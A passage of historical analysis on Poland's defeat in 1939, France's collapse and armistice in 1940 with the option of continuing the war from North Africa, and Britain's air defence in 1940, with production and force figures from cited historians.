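According to the War Department, the Polish command began to order a general withdrawal behind the rivers only on 6 September, when German columns were already reaching them before the Polish troops. Rydz-Śmigły then tried to gather the remaining forces in the south-east, behind the Dniester and Stryj rivers. This area, the "Romanian bridgehead", bordered Romania, a friendly state through which allied supplies might arrive. It would give the army a small refuge if the army could hold it until France attacked.

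On 17 September the Soviet Union invaded from the east with several hundred thousand troops, while nearly all Polish forces were facing the Germans. Rydz-Śmigły ordered his units to withdraw to Romania and Hungary and to fight the Soviets only in self-defence. He and the government crossed into Romania that night.

Poland's leaders did not know that a secret protocol to the German-Soviet pact of 23 August had already divided their country, roughly along the Narew–Vistula–San line, its best defensive position. Stachiewicz quotes the German ambassador's reports from Moscow, in which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, discussed how to justify the Soviet invasion. On 14 September Molotov wanted to wait for Warsaw to fall so that the Soviet Union could claim the Polish state had collapsed. The Red Army invaded three days later, although Warsaw held out until 28 September.

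The plan already had poor prospects before the Soviet invasion ended it. German troops reached Lwów, the main city of the south-east, on 12 September. The largest Polish force still fighting was trapped on the Bzura river west of Warsaw, more than 500 km from the Romanian border.

### If Poland had mobilized a week earlier

Moving only the general mobilization forward by a week would have achieved little, because there were too few trains. The secret call-ups of late August would also have had to move forward, to about the date when the staff was first ready for them. On Stachiewicz's timetable, Poland would then have had about 34 infantry divisions in place on 1 September instead of 20, with the rest following by 3 September, and the Prusy army would have assembled as a single force.

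This assumes that Germany would have kept to its date. Hitler first ordered the attack for 26 August, when many of the divisions called up on the 23rd would still have been forming, and then postponed it. An earlier Polish mobilization might have led him to go ahead that day. It would also have supported the German claim that Poland was the aggressor, when Poland badly needed Britain and France to honour their promises.

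Historians treat the delay as a lesser cause of the defeat. Czarnotta and Moszumański accept that it let the Germans beat the Polish army piece by piece, but they put more weight on the army's poor equipment. A German infantry division had twice the field artillery of a Polish one and about ten times as many automatic weapons. Poland had begun a six-year modernization plan in 1936 and completed only half of what it had scheduled for the first two years. Given these shortages, an extra week would probably have led to a longer campaign with heavier losses and the same result, unless it had given another country time to intervene.

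### If France had attacked in the west

In a military convention signed in Paris on 19 May 1939, France promised to begin air operations immediately and a limited offensive on the third day of its mobilization. If the main German effort was against Poland, France would attack with its main forces from the fifteenth day. Stachiewicz knew that the French army was slow and methodical, but believed it was strong enough to do this while most German forces were in the east.

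Germany had left few troops in the west to stop a French offensive. The War Department counts 11 active and 7 to 10 reserve divisions in the western fortifications, while Stachiewicz expected France to use about 90. French troops advanced only a few kilometres into the Saar from 7 September and halted on the 12th. The promised air offensive didn't take place. On 3 September the head of the French air mission congratulated Stachiewicz on the success of the Polish fighter pilots. Stachiewicz replied that the Polish air force would soon cease to exist unless the allies attacked.

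Zielony lists the lack of an immediate allied offensive among the decisive causes of the defeat, along with German superiority and the Soviet invasion. Alfred Jodl, the German high command's chief of operations, went further at the Nuremberg trials and said that only French and British inaction had saved Germany from collapse in 1939. The balance of forces gives his claim some support, but a French army trained for slow, deliberate attacks might not have broken through quickly.

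France mobilized at the beginning of September and had promised its main attack for the fifteenth day of mobilization, which fell around the 16th. Even if France had kept that promise exactly, the attack would have started more than a week after German tanks reached Warsaw and about a day before the Soviet invasion. The limited offensive, due around 4 September, could have helped sooner, but only if it had frightened Germany into pulling divisions out of Poland within days. A serious French attack might have done great harm to Germany and perhaps made Stalin hesitate, but it could have saved Poland only if the Polish army had held out several weeks longer than it did.

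## France in May and June 1940: beaten with rearmament half finished

France had more time to mobilize than Poland did. It declared war on 3 September 1939, and Germany did not attack until 10 May 1940. In those eight months France finished mobilizing its forces, calling up about five million men and putting its whole army in place. Its industrial mobilization was only partly done, and French planners expected it to run into 1941 and perhaps 1942. France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the attack began.

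### The plan for a long war

In the spring of 1939, the British and French staffs had agreed on the outline of a strategy for a long war. Their armies would stay on the defensive while their navies cut off Germany's imports and their factories made up for its head start in armaments. They would attack only after that. Both countries had empires and could buy from American industry, so they expected to gain strength relative to Germany as the war went on.

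French leaders had believed since 1918 that France would lose another total war if it fought Germany alone, as Ng describes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*. They wanted to buy time for allies to join, for France to mobilize and for economic warfare to take effect. France had 42 million people in 1939 and Germany more than 80 million. Births had fallen so far during the First World War that the French conscript classes of 1936 to 1940 were about half their normal size. The Maginot Line, a belt of forts along the German border, was meant to protect the country while reservists assembled and to save men for use elsewhere.

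The blockade was weaker than in the First World War. Germany could import oil and grain from the Soviet Union after the pact of August 1939, and it still received iron ore from Sweden. The Allies fought in Norway in April 1940 partly to stop the ore shipments, but Chemins de mémoire's *1940* describes that campaign as badly planned and coordinated.

More seriously, the plan gave Germany a good reason to attack early, so France's existing forces would have to stop a full German attack before the blockade or the new factories could make much difference.

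### How far French industry had got

Garraud (2005), in *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940*, describes three French rearmament programmes. The first provided 14 billion francs over four years from September 1936, and the second added 12 billion in the spring of 1938. The third, in the spring of 1939, was worth nearly 65 billion, but it covered 1940 to 1943 and had barely begun when Germany attacked.

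The most detailed production figures are in Journal officiel de la République française's *Comité secret du Mardi 16 Avril 1940* (1948), the transcript of a secret Senate session about three weeks before the attack. The armaments minister, Raoul Dautry, reported this monthly output:

| | October 1939 | January 1940 | March 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm anti-tank guns | 58 | 177 | 281 |
| 47 mm anti-tank guns | 78 | 88 | 151 |
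| 37 mm tank guns | 23 | 74 | 195 |
| Light machine guns | 1,050 | 2,900 | 3,500 |
| 75 mm shells | 243,000 | 388,000 | 1,237,000 |

Dautry was defending his own record, but the increases are too large to be explained by presentation alone. Tank production was slower. Édouard Daladier, the defence minister, said France had 2,250 modern tanks at mobilization and 2,900 in April, or just under 90 new tanks a month.

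Daladier also told the senators that warplane output had risen from 37 a month to more than 200 after late 1938, and to more than 300 in March 1940. Ng puts output at 320 a month as early as September 1939, when the war began, so production seems to have stalled over the winter. The air ministry had been aiming for 1,600 airframes a month by June. To fill the gap, Daladier had ordered about 1,600 aircraft from the United States before the war, and about 600 had reached Casablanca for assembly. He expected another 2,000, but probably not for a year.

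The call-up caused much of the loss in arms production. According to Garraud, the workforce of the armaments industry, excluding aviation, fell from 1.3 million to 650,000 in September 1939. Output dropped that month and the next. The high command put the need for soldiers ahead of the need for skilled workers because it was worried about Germany's larger population, and it coordinated poorly with Dautry's ministry over returning workers to the factories. According to a New York Review of Books review of the historian Ernest May's book on the campaign, conscripts who sat idle until May 1940 might have been more useful in arms factories.

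Factories were also short of machine tools, partly because of a choice the army had made before the war. Senator Pierre Chaumié, reporting for the army committee, explained that the government had asked the high command whether it more urgently needed guns and ammunition or the equipment to make them once war came, and the command chose the guns and ammunition. This gave France larger stocks in September 1939 but slower production afterwards. The choice was reasonable for an army that might have to fight at once, but it did not suit a plan to win in the third or fourth year.

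Dautry said he had always thought France and Britain would need 12 to 15 months to match German output. Even if those months are counted from the outbreak of war, the two countries would not have caught up until the last four months of 1940.

### The breakthrough on the Meuse

The Allies had 151 divisions on the western front in the spring of 1940 and Germany had 135, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018). The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack to come through central Belgium, as in 1914. When Germany invaded the Low Countries on 10 May, he sent his best divisions north, along with most of the British army, to meet the invasion. His central reserve, the Seventh Army, went even further, towards Breda in the Netherlands.

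The main attack came further south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which the French thought a large force could not cross quickly. Five armoured divisions under Ewald von Kleist led it towards Sedan, on the river Meuse, where three of the weakest French reserve divisions held the sector. Allied aircraft spotted armoured columns with bridging equipment on 11 May, but nobody attacked them in strength. The Germans reached Sedan on 12 May and crossed the river the next day. When the front commander ordered bombers to switch from Belgium to Sedan, the local air commander still sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium.

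A reserve behind the Meuse might still have sealed the gap, but Gamelin said he had none left. In the view of *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, he had more reserves than he admitted, but they were scattered along the front. The French also made poor use of the forces they had. Ng describes how they moved an armoured division's heavy tanks away from Sedan to relieve a Maginot fort, although the attack on the fort was a diversion and the real breakthrough was about ten miles away.

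German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, after covering more than 200 km in a week, and cut off the armies in Belgium from most of France. Ships evacuated about 338,000 men from Dunkirk, including 110,000 French soldiers, but the men left their heavy weapons behind. On 5 June the Germans attacked the new French line on the Somme and the Aisne, and by 12 June all the French armies were retreating.

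### Why France survived in 1914

France had lost ground to Germany just as quickly in August 1914. The German army came within about 50 km of Paris before the French and British stopped it at the Marne in early September, and it kept much of the industrial north-east for the rest of the war. 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies (France)* reports that the occupation covered all or part of ten départements and deprived France of 75 per cent of its coal and 80 per cent of its iron ore.

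France mobilized its economy after these losses. On 20 September 1914, about a week after the Battle of the Marne ended, the war minister met leading industrialists in Bordeaux and asked them to make 100,000 shells a day instead of 13,000. The army had taken too many workers in 1914 as well, but within weeks the government let 500,000 of them return to arms factories. Britain later supplied coal and steel. The arms industry grew from 50,000 workers in 1914 to 1.7 million in 1918.

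French industry was better prepared for the Second World War than for the First. Dautry told the senators that factories had made 300,000 shells for the 75 mm field gun in December 1939, the same as in December 1914. Monthly output passed a million shells in March 1940, as it had in February 1915. Factories had also made 1,248 guns in the latest month, compared with one in the corresponding month of the First World War. Industrial readiness therefore can't explain why France survived in 1914 and fell in 1940.

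The position of the French army is a better explanation. In 1914 the French armies retreated towards Paris without being surrounded, and their commander, Joseph Joffre, moved troops by rail from the eastern frontier to the German flank. In 1940 the German breakthrough cut off the best French divisions, and France had no new army to put in front of Paris.

The attackers also moved faster than in 1914, when Joffre's trains could outpace German infantry who had been marching for a month and had left their railheads far behind. France could probably have survived Gamelin's error against an army on foot, because he would have had weeks to bring troops back from Belgium. Against tanks he had a few days. His headquarters also had no radio link to commanders at the front, so the situation had often changed by the time orders arrived.

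Germany also had an enemy in the east in 1914. It moved two army corps from France to East Prussia shortly before the Marne, when a Russian invasion seemed more dangerous than it turned out to be. In 1940 Poland was beaten and the Soviet Union was at peace with Germany, so Germany didn't have to make a similar transfer. Two campaigns are too few to measure the effect of each difference, but none of these differences concerns how many weapons French factories had made.

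### Did France already have enough weapons?

Marshal Philippe Pétain, the new head of the French government, blamed the defeat on "too few children, too few weapons, too few allies". His regime later put Daladier, Gamelin and others on trial at Riom for leaving the country unprepared. Garraud argues that this explanation is largely wrong in the army's case. It also suited Pétain, because it shifted blame from the generals to the politicians of the 1930s.

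The tank figures support Garraud. France had 3,254 tanks on the north-eastern front to Germany's 2,439. French industry built more than 400 of the heavy B1 series before the armistice, while Germany had made at most 300 of its most powerful tank, the Panzer IV. But France put only a third of its tanks in armoured divisions and spread the rest among the infantry. Ng thinks France probably lost the war because it left the Ardennes to third-rate troops.

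Ernest May goes further and argues that France lost through a handful of avoidable errors and might even have won. The reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* objects that a French victory would have required a long chain of "ifs". French tanks did beat German ones at Hannut in Belgium on 13 May, but the German tanks there were mostly lighter models, and a victory there would still have left the French army without a reserve or an efficient command. The reviewer adds that anyone who thinks better generals would have saved France has to explain why it had such poor ones. These are good objections to the claim that France could have defeated Germany, but weaker ones to the claim that it could have survived, which required only holding a line somewhere, as it had in 1914.

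If France had received another six months of tanks and guns before the attack but kept the same deployment, many of the new weapons would have gone to Belgium with the best divisions, where the Germans would have cut them off. If the Seventh Army had been waiting behind the Meuse, France would have had a much better chance of containing the breakthrough, even with the weapons it already had. So the objection that France lost through command and deployment is largely right about the ground battle in May.

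That argument is less convincing for weapons that were only just reaching the troops. The reserve divisions at Sedan were among the last due to receive modern anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns. In April some French units still lacked their 25 mm anti-tank guns, though factories were making nearly 300 a month. A year later, the divisions at Sedan would probably have been much harder to break.

The air force was also unfinished, and Garraud calls it the army's main weakness in equipment. HistoryNet counts about 1,250 modern German fighters in the west against fewer than 920 for all the Allies together. Bombers were further behind because Daladier had given priority to fighters. Production was only part of the problem, since France had 4,360 combat aircraft, more than Germany, but only a quarter were in operational units on the western front. French fighter units flew an average of 0.9 sorties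 a day, compared with 4.0 for the Germans.

By June France was short of weapons on the ground. Garraud estimates that France's remaining armoured and mechanized divisions had some 500 to 600 tanks when the second German offensive began, while Germany had rebuilt its force to more than 2,000. At the rate of the previous winter, French factories would have needed well over a year to make up the difference. The defeat in May had caused this shortage, but production was too slow for France to recover from it.

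Defeat also deprived France of most of what it would have needed to rebuild its forces. Porch notes in *Defeat and Division* that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States also had to rebuild after early defeats. But France had to try with its territory occupied and much of its army in German prison camps, so it depended largely on recruits from its colonies, which had little industry to arm them.

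## The French armistice and the option of fighting on from North Africa

By mid-June 1940 the French army could no longer defend mainland France, but the French government could still have stayed in the war. It had a navy that had barely fought, and it controlled Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and a large empire beyond them. Germany had also overrun Norway and the Netherlands that spring, and their governments carried on from London. French ministers argued for several days about moving to North Africa, and then a new government asked Germany for armistice terms.

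### Capitulation or armistice

A capitulation is a military act in which a commander surrenders his troops, and his government can go on fighting elsewhere with its remaining forces. An armistice is an agreement between governments that stops the fighting by all of a country's forces, including those the enemy has not reached. If only the army in France had capitulated, the fleet and the colonies would have stayed in the war.

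General Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin as commander-in-chief on 19 May, insisted on an armistice. *The defeat of France in 1940* (Gusev, 2024) traces the idea to the morning of 25 May, when General Aimé Doumenc told Weygand that any truce should be political and not military, and Weygand agreed. French military law made it a capital offence for a commander to capitulate in the open field, and Weygand later wrote that no government order could have cleared him of the shame of capitulating. An armistice, unlike a capitulation, would put the responsibility on the politicians.

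Weygand also wanted to keep an army that could maintain order at home. In *Stand and Fight …* (2022), a chapter of *Defeat and Division*, Porch argues that Weygand's fear of an imaginary communist uprising in Paris did much to bring about the armistice. Gusev goes further, arguing that Weygand and Marshal Pétain saw the defeat as a chance to replace the Republic with an authoritarian regime. Pétain did set up such a regime in July, which supports this argument. But Weygand also reported accurately that the front was collapsing, so it is hard to tell how much each motive counted.

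### The cabinet from 10 to 16 June

The government left Paris on 10 June, the day Italy declared war. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted to fight on from North Africa. In March, France and Britain had promised each other not to make a separate peace. Pétain, Reynaud's 84-year-old deputy, supported Weygand.

Weygand first proposed an armistice openly to the whole cabinet on 12 June, at a château near Tours. Reynaud replied that France might consider one with a normal head of state, but that Hitler was Genghis Khan. Most ministers opposed Weygand. Raoul Dautry, the armaments minister, had drafted a memorandum that day calling for the immediate evacuation of troops and industry to North Africa. He thought France could arm a new army there in two years and help defeat Germany between 1943 and 1945. He didn't read it to the cabinet, and gave it to Reynaud only the next day.

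On 13 June the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, flew to Tours, where Reynaud asked on the cabinet's behalf whether Britain would release France from its promise. Churchill said that he understood, meaning only that he had followed Reynaud's French. Paul Baudouin, a junior minister who favoured an armistice, told people that Churchill had consented, and two days later he told Admiral François Darlan, the head of the navy. Darlan had firmly supported fighting on, but he changed his mind. Any evacuation to Africa depended on his ships.

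By the evening of 15 June the government was in Bordeaux. Reynaud proposed that the army in France cease fire while the government, the fleet and the air force went to North Africa. The Dutch had done much the same in May. Weygand rejected the comparison, arguing that a queen could represent her country from abroad but a French prime minister could not, because prime ministers changed so often. When Reynaud ordered him to arrange the ceasefire, Weygand shouted that he would not capitulate. Reynaud's plan would have saved soldiers' lives as surely as an armistice, so the quarrel was about who would take the blame and whether the empire would stop fighting too.

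Camille Chautemps, another deputy prime minister, suggested as a compromise that France ask Germany for its terms. He argued that these would surely be unacceptable and that rejecting them would justify continuing the war. Thirteen ministers supported this and six opposed it, but Reynaud got them to wait for Britain's reply.

On 16 June, Britain agreed that France could ask for terms if the French fleet sailed to British ports before negotiations began. Then General Charles de Gaulle, a junior defence minister, telephoned from London with a British proposal to merge the two countries into one state. No minister supported the union when Reynaud read it out. He took no vote, but he believed that most of the cabinet now wanted an armistice, and he resigned at about nine that evening. He seems to have hoped that President Albert Lebrun would ask him to form a new cabinet, but Lebrun appointed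 Pétain.

Gusev compares the accounts of those present and concludes that the ministers were split 12 to 12. Churchill wrote in his 1949 memoirs that the outcome had depended on "a dozen chances, each measured by a hair's-breadth". The division was certainly close, but a narrow majority for Reynaud might not have been enough to keep France fighting. Weygand had already disobeyed a direct order, Darlan had changed sides, and Reynaud had found no general he thought suitable to replace Weygand.

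Pétain asked for an armistice that night. On 17 June, five days before an agreement, he announced on the radio that the fighting must stop, and some soldiers laid down their arms. Weygand had ordered troops in the interior to stay where they were, even if the Germans were about to capture them. According to Gusev, Germany took 1.1 million of its French prisoners after 16 June. *The War Is Over for Us* (2022), another chapter of Porch's book, gives a total of about 1.8 million.

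The armistice of 22 June let Germany occupy three-fifths of France. Pétain's government, which soon moved to Vichy, kept the south and the empire, and the fleet had to stay in its home ports. Chautemps had expected terms that France could not accept, but the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had told his Italian counterpart that Germany should offer terms France would sign, so that France would not go on fighting.

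### The *Massilia* and General Noguès

The move to Africa remained possible for several days after Pétain took office. Churchill's *The Men of Vichy Foil Resistance in Africa* describes a plan, discussed on 18 June, for Pétain to stay in France while Chautemps went to Africa to act in his name. Pétain did not object at first. Weygand feared that the plan would wreck the negotiations, and the politician Pierre Laval pressed Lebrun not to leave.

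Darlan provided the liner *Massilia* for politicians who wanted to go to North Africa. Churchill thought Darlan liked the idea of putting his critics on a ship he controlled. The *Massilia* sailed on 21 June with more than twenty deputies, including the former ministers Georges Mandel and Édouard Daladier. Two days later the passengers learned that the government had signed the armistice, and the captain refused to take them to England.

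When they reached Casablanca on 24 June, Mandel tried to publish a proclamation setting up a resistance government with himself as prime minister. General Charles Noguès, the commander in French North Africa, stopped it. A magistrate released Mandel for lack of a case, but Noguès had him arrested again and put back on the ship. Two British envoys flew to Morocco to meet Mandel, but the French authorities did not let them see him.

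Noguès had urged the government to continue the war, and he worried about unrest among North African veterans after the armistice was signed. His refusal to act alone mattered more than Mandel's willingness, because Noguès commanded the troops. Mandel and a few other politicians on a liner could not form a government against the wishes of both the army and the navy.

### Who and what could have crossed

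The government itself could have left. It had ships, and German troops had not reached Bordeaux. Lebrun and the presidents of both chambers of parliament were prepared to go, and their presence would have given an exiled government a good claim to be the legal one.

Moving the army would have been much harder. Algiers is roughly 750 km from Marseille, while Dover is only some 70 km from Dunkirk, so each ship could have made far fewer trips than in the Dunkirk evacuation. Most of the men Germany captured after 16 June could not have escaped by sea in the time available. An earlier start would have saved more of them, especially specialists and trained officers, but the army in North Africa would still have consisted mainly of troops already there.

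The French general and historian Albert Merglen (1993), in *La France pouvait continuer la guerre en Afrique française du Nord*, gives the fullest count of French forces in Africa and the Levant (Syria and Lebanon). He relies partly on Truchet (1955), in *L'armistice de 1940 et l'Afrique du Nord*, and on army records. By his count, North Africa had 410,000 officers and men, 800 aircraft and 400 modern tanks, with reserves of ammunition, fuel and spare parts. Workshops at Casablanca were assembling another 363 American aircraft. French West Africa and the Levant together had 204,000 more troops.

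In *The Wisdom of a Great Leader* (2022), Porch puts the force in North Africa after the armistice at roughly 100,000 men. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 410,000, because France had demobilized in the meantime. But the 410,000 figure counts men in uniform, not divisions ready for battle. In June the government had also sent 100,000 young recruits to North Africa, who would have needed training and weapons. The army could probably have defended Tunisia and Morocco against a moderate attack, but it could not have returned to Europe for years.

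### The western Mediterranean

North Africa could have been a sanctuary only if the Allies controlled the sea between it and Europe. In June 1940 their naval position was good. Porch (2019), in *El camino hacia la victoria*, a history of the war in the Mediterranean, ranks the French navy fourth in the world and the Italian fifth. The French at Oran and the British at Gibraltar could together dominate the western basin. After France left the war, Italy had more ships than Britain in the Mediterranean in every class except battleships and aircraft carriers.

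Even after the French navy stopped fighting, the Italian navy didn't use its advantage. It had no working radar, trained little at night and cooperated badly with the air force. Its admirals were reluctant to risk ships that Italian industry could not replace. A smaller British force chased the Italian fleet back towards its own coast in July 1940. In November British torpedo aircraft crippled much of that fleet in harbour at Taranto, and in March 1941 the British sank three cruisers and two destroyers off Cape Matapan. If the French navy had kept fighting, Italy would have had even less chance of covering an invasion of Algeria.

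An exiled fleet would have had trouble with repairs because it would have lost the dockyards in France. Merglen answers that the battleship *Richelieu* later went to the United States for repair and rearmament, but that was in 1943, when the United States was at war. In 1940 it was neutral, and French ships would have competed with British ones for British yards.

Aircraft were a greater threat than the Italian fleet. In May 1941 German aircraft inflicted such heavy losses on the British navy during the evacuation of Crete that it had to abandon the operation. If Germany had moved a large air force to Sicily and Sardinia, French ships would have needed fighter cover from North African airfields, and that cover would have depended on American aircraft and parts. The Allies could very probably have held the western Mediterranean in 1940, but it is less certain that they could have held all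 of it in 1941.

### Would Spain have let German forces through?

German troops could have attacked Morocco by land through Spain, but they would still have had to cross the Strait of Gibraltar. The Spanish dictator, Francisco Franco, met Hitler on 23 October 1940 and in December refused to allow a German attack on Gibraltar. Merglen takes this as evidence that Spain was too poor and exhausted by its civil war to join another war. Porch disagrees about Franco's intentions, quoting the historian Paul Preston's view that Franco believed blindly in an Axis victory and was determined to join the war. In mid-June 1940 Franco had given up neutrality for "non-belligerence" and occupied the international city of Tangier.

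The negotiations between Hitler and Franco are weaker evidence than Merglen suggests. Franco wanted French Morocco and the Oran region of Algeria in return for joining the war. Hitler didn't want to promise them because he feared the French colonies would then go over to the Allies. If those colonies had already been fighting Germany, Hitler would have had less reason to refuse. Franco also asked for weapons, food and fuel, which Germany could not easily spare, and the British navy controlled Spain's imports of food and oil. Franco might still have refused to join the war, but nobody can infer that from what he did after France signed an armistice.

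Merglen's argument about transport is much stronger. A German infantry division needed at least 50 trains, and the Spanish railway to the south could take six a day. At that rate, one division would have taken more than eight days to move and ten would have taken twelve weeks. Spain also used a wider track than France, so the Germans would have had to change trains at the border. Operation Felix, the plan to capture Gibraltar, scheduled the main assault for 25 days after German troops crossed into Spain. An army bound for Morocco would then still have had to cross about 15 km of water. On these figures, the Germans could not have landed ten divisions in Spanish Morocco within three weeks, the scenario some French defenders of the armistice imagined.

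### Other routes for an attack

Italy had 14 divisions in Libya. To reach Tunis, they would have had to break through the fortified Mareth Line and cover about 500 km of difficult country. The Italian army's record makes it unlikely that they would have succeeded. Twenty Italian divisions had failed to break a much smaller French force in the Alps in June. The army in Libya did not invade Egypt until 13 September and stopped after a few days, and in December 31,000 British troops routed it.

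Germany could also have crossed from Sicily to Tunisia, a distance of about 150 km. It crossed quickly in November 1942, but the Vichy government had ordered French troops in Tunisia to let the Germans in. In the summer of 1940 Germany had no comparable force in Sicily, and its parachute division had only four battalions after losses in the Netherlands and Belgium. Germany used 22,000 men to take Crete from the air in May 1941 and lost about 6,700 of them.

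Merglen also points out that the German military history office searched for a plan to occupy French North Africa in 1940 and found none. One objection is that the armistice had made such a plan unnecessary. Merglen replies that in December 1940, when Hitler heard rumours that Weygand might lead the colonies back into the war, he ordered preparations to occupy the rest of France but none to invade Africa. This reply is only partly convincing, because by December Hitler was preparing to invade the Soviet Union, while in July he might have given Africa a higher priority.

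On 15 July Germany demanded eight airfields near Casablanca and the use of the railway from Tunis to Rabat. The Vichy government refused, and Hitler did nothing. In October he told Mussolini that the French colonies in North Africa would be extremely difficult to conquer.

An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1951) takes the opposite view, that the armistice saved North Africa from German occupation and decisively influenced the outcome of the war. Germany did leave the territory alone, and American and British troops landed there in 1942. But the transport figures suggest that Germany would have struggled to take it in 1940 even without an armistice. Churchill thought that Hitler would have had to choose between Africa and his plans for Britain or Russia, and that the Allies could have moved troops into Morocco faster than Germany. He had wanted France to keep fighting, but his view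 fits the rest of the evidence. In 1944 he had suggested over lunch that France's failure to go to Africa had perhaps turned out for the best, but he later said that this was never his considered opinion.

### Weapons without factories

North Africa had no large arms industry, so its defenders would have depended on existing stocks and imports. Merglen cites Levisse-Touze (1985), in *La poursuite de la guerre en Afrique française du nord*, for the region's food supplies and its cobalt, manganese and zinc. These resources would have helped feed the population and pay for imports, but Dautry's memorandum implies that building factories to use them would have taken years.

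American supplies were a better prospect in the short run. Merglen takes the figures from the historian Jean-Louis Crémieux-Brilhac. On 4 June a French mission obtained an American promise of 250,000 shells for the 75 mm field gun within six weeks, rising to 2 million a month after three months. The United States also agreed to hand over 1,000 guns of the same type, with a million shells, and 10,000 machine guns from its army's stocks. These could have reached Africa by late summer, before Germany could have prepared a large invasion.

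The promise was probably worth less than these numbers suggest. American munitions production was still very small in 1940, and Britain, which had left its heavy weapons at Dunkirk, needed the same stocks. The 75 mm gun was an old design, and the mission's list included no tanks or anti-aircraft guns. American supplies could have kept the existing army in ammunition, but Dautry's two years looks like a realistic minimum for building a modern army able to attack.

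North Africa was probably defensible through the winter of 1940–41, mainly because its enemies would have struggled to get there. Porch is generally wary of counterfactual histories of 1940, but he too describes the chance to fight on from the colonies as a real one that the cabinet and high command threw away. French historians haven't settled whether the armistice was a "mistake or necessity", the question in the subtitle of *L'armistice de juin 1940*, a conference volume edited by Ricalens and Poyer (2011).

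Weygand and Pétain chose an armistice because they expected Britain to give in quickly and a peace treaty to follow soon, which would bring the prisoners home. They did not base the choice on a careful study of North Africa's defences. If the war had ended that autumn, moving to Africa would have lost France the unoccupied zone for little benefit. Britain's decision to fight on, which France's leaders did not foresee, made the armistice look much worse.

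### Norway and the Netherlands

Norway's king and government fled Oslo when Germany invaded on 9 April 1940. They moved north with the fighting for two months and sailed for Britain on 7 June. The Norwegian army capitulated three days later, but the government remained at war. It had no militarily important territory left, but it controlled about a thousand merchant ships, which carried Allied cargo for the rest of the war.

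The Dutch queen, Wilhelmina, and her ministers left for London on 13 May, and the Dutch commander surrendered most of his forces the next day. Reynaud later proposed the same arrangement for France. The exiled Dutch government still had the Dutch East Indies, with their oil, until Japan conquered them in 1942. Exile did not guarantee that it would fight on. The prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, wanted to negotiate with Germany, and in September 1940 Wilhelmina replaced him with Pieter Gerbrandy, who wanted to continue the war. Lebrun had faced a similar choice in June and appointed Pétain, who wanted an armistice.

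France still had territory, several hundred thousand soldiers and a large navy with which to continue the war, but its government would not use them. Norway's government wanted to continue but had almost no territory on which to raise an army, so it had to wait for its allies to defeat Germany. De Gaulle called on the French to keep fighting in a broadcast from London on 18 June 1940, but at first he had very few troops. After the Allied landings in November 1942, nearly 500,000 soldiers from French North Africa, slightly more than half of them from the indigenous population, fought in Tunisia, Italy, France and Germany. The men had been there in 1940, but they rejoined the war only after the leadership changed and the Americans supplied weapons.

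## Britain in 1940: survival behind a sea barrier

French leaders asked for an armistice partly because they expected Britain to give in soon afterwards. By June 1940 German troops held the French coast about 33 km from Dover. German tanks had covered about six times that distance in the week before they reached the Channel. To cross it, the army needed ships and a way to protect them from British aircraft and warships. Germany had prepared almost none of this before the summer and had only until the autumn storms to get ready.

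### The War Cabinet, 26 to 28 May

The Channel could protect Britain only if its government chose to keep fighting, and in late May ministers disagreed about whether to explore peace terms. The proposal was to approach Hitler through Mussolini, since Italy was still neutral. The five members of the War Cabinet argued about it through nine meetings in three days. They were Churchill, who had been prime minister for just over two weeks; his predecessor, Neville Chamberlain; the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax; and the Labour leaders Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood.

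Halifax wanted to find out whether Hitler would accept terms that left Britain independent, and to fight on if he wouldn't. He thought Britain might get better terms before France left the war and German bombers reached the aircraft factories than it would three months later. Churchill replied that Hitler would not offer acceptable terms to a country that looked beaten, and that the terms would be no worse if Britain fought and lost. He also feared that once talks began, the public would lose the will to resist.

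The central question was whether Britain could ask for terms without weakening itself. Churchill thought it could not, and there was soon some evidence for his view when French soldiers began laying down their arms before their government had seen any German terms, though the French army was already beaten.

Chamberlain wavered and then sided with Churchill. On 28 May Churchill spoke to about 25 ministers from outside the War Cabinet, who backed him strongly, and the War Cabinet dropped the idea that evening. Ships had so far brought back only about 25,000 men from Dunkirk, so the ministers decided to fight on without knowing whether they would still have an army.

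### The air defence system

To invade Britain, Germany first needed control of the air. Otherwise British bombers could attack the invasion fleet in harbour, and the German navy was too small to hold off British warships without help from aircraft. Germany also needed enough shipping to carry an army, and control of the crossing for as long as that army needed supplies. Hitler ordered preparations on 16 July. Two weeks later the navy told him it could not be ready before mid-September. The main air offensive began on 13 August, so the German air force, the Luftwaffe, had about a month to win control of the air.

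Britain had been preparing for an air attack since the 1930s. The National WWII Museum's *The Battle of Britain* describes most of the system, which worked in roughly this order:

1. Radar stations on the coast detected aircraft over the sea. They could reach 200 miles (320 km) but worked best within about 80 miles (130 km). Other stations watched for low-flying aircraft, out to about 30 miles.
2. Once the raiders had crossed the coast, some 30,000 volunteer observers at more than 1,000 posts tracked them and telephoned reports.
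3. At Fighter Command's headquarters near London, staff in a "filter room" compared the radar reports and worked out a single track for each raid. Other staff showed the raids on a large map with markers.
4. Headquarters passed the tracks to regional groups, whose controllers chose which squadrons to send up.
5. Controllers at the main airfields guided the pilots by radio until they could see the enemy.

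A bomber flying at 300 km/h took about 25 minutes to cover 130 km, which usually gave British fighters enough time to take off and climb, so they could wait on the ground instead of wearing out pilots and engines on patrol. German formations got no radar guidance after take-off. The Luftwaffe knew about the radar stations but didn't understand how much Britain's defence depended on them, and its few attacks on the masts did little lasting damage.

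### Fighters and pilots

The aircraft figures in this table come from Dye's *Logistics and the Battle of Britain*. The British pilot figures come from Moore's *Going downhill* (2021) and count only pilots fit for operations. The German pilot figures are less reliable because they come from a web page, WW2DB's *German Luftwaffe Single-Engined Fighter Pilot Strength, Aug-Oct 1940*, which copies them from a book.

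| | Fighter Command | Luftwaffe |
|---|---|---|
| Single-engined fighters, 10–11 August | 1,095 | 934 |
| Single-engined fighters built in September | 467 | 218 |
| Single-engined fighters lost on operations, July–October | over 900 | about 600 |
| Fighter pilots, around 1 August | 1,046 | 906 |
| Fighter pilots, around 1 November | 1,042 | 735 |

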